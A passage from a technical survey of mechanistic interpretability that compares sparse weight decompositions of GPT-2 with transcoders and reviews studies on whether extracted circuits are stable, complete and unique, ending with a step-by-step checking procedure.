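The sparse factors gave circuits with far fewer connections. On the year-comparison task, with removed units set to zero, the sparser of two versions needed 12,303 connections to keep the full margin, while a transcoder needed 184,320. Each transcoder unit connects to all 3,072 inputs and all 768 outputs, so the transcoder's total corresponds to 48 units. The sparse units average 768 connections each, so their total corresponds to about 16 units. Of the 15-fold difference, a factor of about five comes from having fewer connections per unit and a factor of about three from having fewer units.

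A control experiment supports this reading. Yan and colleagues also split the matrix exactly, using singular value decomposition or random directions, so that every unit connects to everything. The resulting circuits needed more connections than the sparse ones, but on some tasks about as few units.

Errors add up when the method replaces the whole model. The loss was 3.90 with all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small in factored form. Yan and colleagues reduced it to 3.44 by training the nonzero entries further. A sparse model of the kind Gao and colleagues trained reached a similar loss, 3.45, after 2.9 billion tokens, while the factored model used 20.6 million. But the factored model started from GPT-2, and its count excludes the tokens used to train GPT-2. After the extra training, the circuits also describe a retrained copy, which may no longer work exactly as GPT-2 does.

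The factored model's circuits were about as good as the sparse model's on two tasks. On name completion and code documentation, removing the sparse model's circuits barely lowered the margin or raised it. The choice of candidates may explain part of this result, because only MLP neurons were candidates for the sparse model, and name completion in GPT-2 relies heavily on attention heads.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether a single unit can guide an edit. On the prompt "The opposite of up is", they used one unit's reading direction to push the model towards "down" and away from "left". The strongest edit they show raised the margin of "down" over "left" from 3.26 to 3.48 and hardly affected seven unrelated prompts. A simpler edit, which used the activations on the prompt itself instead of a unit, achieved a better tradeoff, so the decomposition was unnecessary for changing one answer on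 one prompt.

### Measuring interactions inside one layer

After splitting a matrix into units, a researcher can measure how those units interact. Yan and colleagues did this for both matrices of the MLP in GPT-2's layer 8. Between the two matrices, each neuron applies the GELU, a smooth version of the ReLU.

The second matrix comes after the GELU, so its units' contributions add up without interacting at that point. Yan and colleagues instead measured the correlation between contributions. Of all pairs of the 768 units, 95% had a correlation below 0.005 in absolute value, though the strongest pair reached 0.345. Low correlation makes it easier to tell the units apart, but later layers can still make their effects depend on each other.

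The first matrix comes before the GELU, where real interactions can occur. Yan and colleagues took the 128 units with the largest effects and tested all 8,128 pairs on 8,192 tokens. For each pair, they computed the layer's output with both units present, with each one removed, and with both removed, and combined the four results using the pairwise interaction formula. They divided the typical size of the interaction by the geometric mean of the two units' own effects.

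For the strongest pair, the interaction size was 2.1 and the two units had effects of 11.1 and 8.1. The geometric mean of the effects is √(11.1 × 8.1) ≈ 9.5, so the ratio of the interaction to this mean is 0.22.

| Interaction ratio | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.10 | 2,130 | 26% |
| At least 0.15 | 113 | 1.4% |
| At least 0.20 | 4 | 0.05% |

The average ratio was 0.093. A few units appeared in many of the strongest pairs, much like the few highly interactive subcomponents in the four-block model. This measurement is more informative than the four-block model's score because it shows how much the layer's output changes, not just whether two parts are active on the same neurons.

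Each interaction is small compared with the units' own effects, but each unit can interact with 127 others in the test. If the units had similar effects and their interactions pointed in unrelated directions, one unit's interactions would combine to about √127 × 0.093 ≈ 1.05 times its own effect. This estimate is rough because it ignores interactions among three or more units, but it suggests that a circuit that leaves out many units at once can give a badly wrong estimate of another unit's effect, even if no single omission matters much.

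Like the score for the four-block model, the ratio can miss strong but rare interactions. Each unit is also a piece of a matrix and may not match a single feature, so these numbers do not measure how often features interact.

Attention shows interactions between units more directly, because every attention score is a sum of products between a unit on the query side (the token that receives information) and a unit on the key side (the token that supplies it). Each pair acts like an AND, contributing nothing if either activation is zero. Yan and colleagues screened the weights for strong pairs and tested the best candidates on three prompts. In the clearest case, removing one query unit shifted attention sharply towards the first word and changed one attention probability by 0.775. They selected this case from 2,160 combinations of pairs and prompts, so it shows that such effects exist but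 doesn't establish that they are typical.

### Costs side by side

Researchers can also train a dictionary on narrower data, and Vigouroux and Sharkey mention two examples. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on selected subdomains to find rare concepts that broadly trained ones miss. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) used only clinical text, so that all of the dictionary's capacity would go to features of that domain. Both studies aimed to find better features in the chosen domain rather than to reduce computation.

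The table compares the main experiments. The token counts for the targeted searches include repeats, and the memory column gives the number of parts or weights each method must store.

| Method | Examples | Computation | Memory | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* | General text | 100% (reference) | 38,912 candidate parts | All 24 matrices of a 4-block model, all behaviour |
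| Christensen and Riggs | Isolated prompts | | | One layer of GPT-2 small |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey, CSS | About 1.6 billion tokens each of CSS and general text | About 7% | 6,584 candidate parts | The same 24 matrices, on CSS only |
| Vigouroux and Sharkey, imports | 2 prompts and about 246 million tokens of general text | | 64 or 96 candidate parts per matrix | A 12-block model, on two prompts |
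| Yan and colleagues, one matrix | 16,384 tokens, plus 600 to 80,000 examples per task | | 1.2 million nonzero weights, half the original number | One matrix of GPT-2 small, all behaviour |
| Yan and colleagues, whole model | 20.6 million tokens, plus task examples | | 26.8 million nonzero weights | All 48 matrices of GPT-2 small, all behaviour |
| Single-domain sparse autoencoders | Text from one domain | | | Activations in that domain |

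## Checks on whether extracted circuits are stable and complete

Most of the circuits described so far came from one search, using one set of examples and one ablation method. Some researchers have started repeating searches with different examples, random starts, ablation methods or ways of comparing results. Repetition shows whether a circuit is stable, but not whether it is complete, since a search can miss the same backup component every time. Most of these studies examine task circuits, in which edges connect whole attention heads and MLP layers. The checks on targeted decomposition are closer to tests of circuits from one feature to another.

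The usual measure of agreement between circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges each score 50/150, or 0.33, if they share 50 edges, and about 0.8 if they share 89.

### Scores that vary between examples

Many circuit searches score each edge on a set of examples and average the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the scores vary before averaging. When they computed each edge's exact effect in GPT-2 small one example at a time, the standard deviation across examples was often about half the mean. It often exceeded the mean when they used the gradient estimates of edge attribution patching.

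Variation in edge scores across examples makes a search with few examples unreliable. Suppose two edges have average effects of 1 and 0.9, and the circuit has room for only one. If their scores vary independently, with standard deviations of half their means, a search with ten examples picks the wrong edge about a third of the time. The search needs about 180 examples for the difference between the edges to reach twice its standard error, or about 720 if the standard deviations equal the means.

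Méloux and colleagues also repeated the whole search on 100 new datasets, each made by drawing examples at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed. The resulting circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.56, averaged over three models and three tasks. The index was 0.79 with freshly generated examples and 0.80 with rephrased prompts.

However, many of these circuits were poor. Those from the redrawn datasets disagreed with the full model on 44% of examples on average, so their instability is weak evidence about good circuits. A comparison on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is more informative, because two versions of the search on the task of comparing years gave circuits that disagreed with the model on only 19% and 20% of examples. One circuit had 28 edges and the other had 10, and they shared only three (a Jaccard index of 0.086). The two versions differed in how they combined the scores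 and in what they substituted for the deleted activations.

A better scoring formula can reduce the variation. Integrated gradients multiply an activation's total change by its average gradient along the path. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead multiplies each small change by the gradient at that point, then adds up the products. Suppose an activation stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises to 2 in the second half, while its gradient is 3 in the first half and 1 in the second. Integrated gradients multiply the total change of 2 by the average gradient of 2, giving 4. The new formula gives 0 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 2, because it ignores the gradient where the activation isn't changing. Across samples of 1,000 examples, circuits from the new formula overlapped at least as much as those from the old one and were about equally faithful.

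### Sentences with a different form

Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences that test subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups, depending on the sentence template. They overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits in Pythia-160M and circuits for two other tasks also depended on the template. Training with sparse weights did not solve the problem. Overlap between templates rose as the weights became sparser, but in one of the two tasks tested, overlap with unrelated tasks rose about as much.

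Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since nobody can list every template. They describe one case in which activations were taken from a sentence chosen to encourage plural verbs and patched through a circuit into another sentence, where they encouraged singular verbs. Low overlap between the circuits for different templates does not by itself show that the model computes the answer differently for each template.

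A very bad faithfulness score on a single example can also be misleading. If changing the prompt moves the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's output by 0.11, the changes differ by only 0.1, but the relative error is 10 because that difference is divided by 0.01. For one agreement sentence, the relative error was 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit and about 80 with a larger one. Wu and colleagues found that extreme errors usually occurred where the full model's output barely changed.

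### Different circuits, one mechanism?

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested directly whether circuits with different edges do the same thing. Their main task was copying a word. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and the correct continuation was the target. The task is the same whatever the words are, so they varied only how common the words were in the training text. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, and drew three separate sets of examples for each. Running ACDC, the greedy search, on five Pythia models gave 75 circuits.

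| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88% | 86% |

Most of the differences between circuits came from repeating the search rather than from changing the band. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet circuits were about as accurate on another sample from their band as on their own sample, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

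In every model above 70M parameters, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The edges that appeared in all five were not enough, and in the largest model they kept only 14% of the accuracy. This would be expected if several routes can do the same job, because when some searches keep route A and others keep route B, the edges common to all searches include neither route. A researcher who repeats a search should therefore keep the edges found in most runs, not only those found in every run.

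Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table. In six models, ablations confirmed that the attention heads in the last three layers did the copying and the MLP layers there did the lookup. Circuits for the same rule had a Jaccard index of 0.79 and worked on each other's examples. Circuits for different rules had an index of 0.21, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

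This control makes it unlikely that the copying circuits contain large differences that the tests missed. Subject-verb agreement gave a similar result, with circuits scoring at most two percentage points higher on their own band than on others. But there are several reasons not to treat the copying circuits as fully interchangeable:

- In the largest model, circuits found on common words were right on only 72% of prompts with rarer words, while circuits found on rarer words were right on 92% of prompts with common words. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Even so, the smaller circuits leave out something that rare words need.
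- Swapping activations between bands almost always made the model give the answer from the other prompt. But the swaps that worked best were in late layers, where the activations may already contain the answer, so they don't show that earlier steps are the same.
- One test added the edges specific to a band to the edges common to all five conditions. The gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the band itself. However, the gains match the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuits, so the test probably added every remaining edge and not just those specific to one band.
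- The edges connect whole components. Two circuits could use the same attention head for different features, and Makou and colleagues did not test for this.

How researchers test a circuit can also hide differences. Many studies use what Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of a selected component, including edges that the search rejected. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all conditions by 85 percentage points. A circuit described by its edges needs a test that keeps only those edges.

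The copying study changed the words in the prompt but kept its form. Wu and colleagues changed the form, but they did not systematically test whether circuits from one template work on another. The circuits they found for different templates could therefore also be different parts of one mechanism.

### Why several circuits can pass the same test

Even unlimited data may not single out one circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several faithful circuits with little overlap can exist for the same task. The proof relies on the number of possible circuits. If four edges contribute 1, 2, 3 and 4 to an answer, the first and last add up to 5, and so do the middle two. With 40 edges there are about a trillion subsets, and many have nearly the same total. If the model scores the right answer clearly above the others, small differences in the total don't change its prediction.

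A single circuit can also have several explanations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) lists every candidate explanation for small networks that compute logical functions. XOR, for example, can be written as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Four of the 56 possible formulas for XOR fitted the same network.

More varied interventions can sometimes distinguish between circuits that reproduce the output equally well. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), two nodes A and B both copy an input X, and the output is A OR B. When the nodes outside the circuit are set to 0, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all reproduce the output perfectly. A preference for small circuits leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. But if X is 1 and a researcher forces A to 0, the full network still outputs 1, because of B, while the circuit {A} outputs 0. Only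 {A, B} matches the full network under every such change.

Alternative circuits also exist in trained language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. In one experiment, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons, so a neuron's measured importance can depend on the ablation method as well as on the model.

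### Agreement created by the comparison

High overlap between circuits can be as misleading as low overlap. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They compared circuits from a dense model with circuits from a model in which 75% of the weights were zero.

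The extracted graphs were of three kinds. The first was a compact circuit that preserves the model's prediction. The second also included components that read, write and route information. The third was the smallest graph found that stayed within a fixed limit on the loss.

Sheng and Fu compared the ten attention heads with the most connections in each graph and found that the overlap between the dense and sparse models came mostly from how the software broke ties. Many heads had the same score, and the software took tied heads in a fixed order, so it often picked the same ones in both models. The average Jaccard index was 0.67 with this fixed order, about what two models would score if they shared eight of the ten heads, and 0.03 when Sheng and Fu broke ties at random.

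An overlap index means little without a random baseline. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an index of 0.163, about the same as the 0.155 expected from random choices weighted by the scores. Extracting a graph twice from the same sparse model gave an index between 0.78 and 0.80, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of the same size.

Sheng and Fu's ranking of three training histories by the size of the resulting circuits was more stable. It stayed the same when they repeated the extraction of the compact circuit, and when they split each attention head's query and key sides in the two larger graphs. But the ranking changed for the third graph when they raised the limit on the loss from 0.04 to 0.08. A claim that one model has a larger circuit than another may therefore hold only at a particular loss limit.

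The size of the units also affects how well circuits agree. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits made of whole components were similar across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks, because they contained mostly the same MLP layers. Circuits made of neurons differed between tasks, but also between examples of the same task. Good agreement between circuits of whole components may therefore show only that the model uses the same MLP layers for almost everything.

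### Repeating a targeted decomposition

Vigouroux and Sharkey searched from two random starts for the parts of a four-block model that process "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". They matched each subcomponent from one run with the most similar one from the other and compared the directions that the two read and write.

The reading directions were very similar. The writing directions also agreed well overall, but less so in the query and key matrices of the attention layers. Attention depends on the product of what these two matrices write, so a decomposition can change both directions together without affecting the output. For example, the product is 1 whether both write along (1, 0) or both write along (0, 1). Training mixes original and extracted parts to prevent this, but Vigouroux and Sharkey suspect that some drift remains.

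Two runs can give different results without either being wrong. For example, one run might split the identity matrix in the toy network along (1, 0) and (0, 1), while another splits it along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The parts differ, but their sum is the same, so researchers should compare the sums for mechanisms like this.

Two full decompositions of the same model had average similarities of 0.48 for writing directions and 0.51 for reading directions. The targeted runs agreed better, but their task was much easier because they only had to account for two memorised phrases.

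The other check used nested targets, comparing a joint search on both prompts with a separate search on each. If the method finds real mechanisms, the joint search should find the subcomponents for numpy plus those for pandas. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint search, 69 had a strong match in at least one single-prompt search: 18 only in the numpy search, 19 only in the pandas search and 32 in both.

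Neither check can reliably detect when mechanisms that always occur together have been merged. Such merging probably explains much of the gap between these 77 subcomponents and the full decomposition's 1,708. Both prompts contain "import" and "as", so a single subcomponent that handles both words could appear in all three searches and count as a match. To separate the two words, the target data would need prompts with only one of them, such as "import os" or "known as".

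### Looking for hidden backups

Repeated searches can also miss backups. Suppose two attention layers can each copy the right answer, and each adds 6 to its log-odds. With both layers, the probability of the right answer is almost 1. With one, it is still 0.998. A method that penalises the number of active parts will keep one layer and omit the other, since the second adds so little to the probability.

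Vigouroux and Sharkey's test is Wang and colleagues' completeness test applied to one part at a time. It removes the same part from the full model and, separately, from the circuit alone. In this example, removing the first layer from the full model leaves a probability of 0.998, because the second layer takes over. Removing it from the circuit leaves a probability of 0.5 if there are two possible answers. The difference shows that the circuit is missing a backup.

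The test works reliably only under two conditions:

1. **Removing the part from the full model does almost no damage.** Vigouroux and Sharkey required the Kullback–Leibler divergence to rise by less than 0.1. If the model's predictions change a lot, the damage in the two settings is no longer comparable.
2. **Removing the part from the circuit does clear damage.** They required a rise of more than 0.2.

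The first condition means that the test can miss weak backups. If the second layer added only 2 to the log-odds, removing the first would lower the probability from almost 1 to 0.88, a divergence of about 0.13, and the test would not count the second layer as a backup even though it is one.

To try the test on a known case, Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small transformer to copy a number from 1 to 15. During training, they randomly switched off one of its two attention layers, so each layer learned to copy by itself. The targeted decomposition missed many of the copying parts, and the test revealed this by flagging the parts the decomposition kept as having hidden backups.

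The preliminary signs of missing backups in the CSS decomposition also come from this test. The numpy and pandas decomposition of the 12-block model showed no clear sign of them, but this is only weak evidence of completeness because a small fraction of the subcomponents met both conditions. Removing a part often did more damage in the full model than in the circuit.

### A procedure for checking a circuit

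These studies suggest the following checks for a circuit from one feature to another:

1. **Vary the features that occur together.** List what stays constant across the target examples and which features always appear as a pair. Add examples that contain one without the other, and use several sentence templates. For features that might interact, include examples with neither, each one alone and both.
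2. **Resample the examples.** Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest at least 100 resamples and an average Jaccard index above 0.8. Break ties at random, and compare the index with that of random circuits of the same size.
3. **Change the random start and the settings.** For weight components, compare the reading and writing directions, or the sums of parts that belong to one mechanism. Repeat the search on nested targets.
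4. **If the circuits differ, exchange their examples.** Run each circuit on the inputs used to find the others, keeping only its selected edges. If all of them still work, they may be alternative parts of one mechanism. In that case, keep the edges that most searches agree on and test the combined circuit again.
5. **Ablate in both directions.** Use both noising and denoising, since each can miss causes that the other finds. Also run the circuit alone, and run the model without the circuit. Repeat the tests with a second kind of ablation.
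6. **Search for backups.** Remove each part from the circuit and from the full model. If the damage is much smaller in the full model, look for parts whose effect grows after the removal, add them to the circuit and test again.

Repeating a search can use up the computation that a partial extraction saves. Each CSS decomposition takes about 7% of the full computation, so 100 of them would take as much as seven full ones. Makou and colleagues' extractions for the copying task took about 736 GPU-hours. Resampling takes much less computation for methods that average per-example scores, because researchers can store the scores and resample them without rerunning the model. For methods that need more computation, a few runs on deliberately different examples are probably more useful than many runs on similar ones, since more examples of the same kind cannot separate features that always occur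 together.
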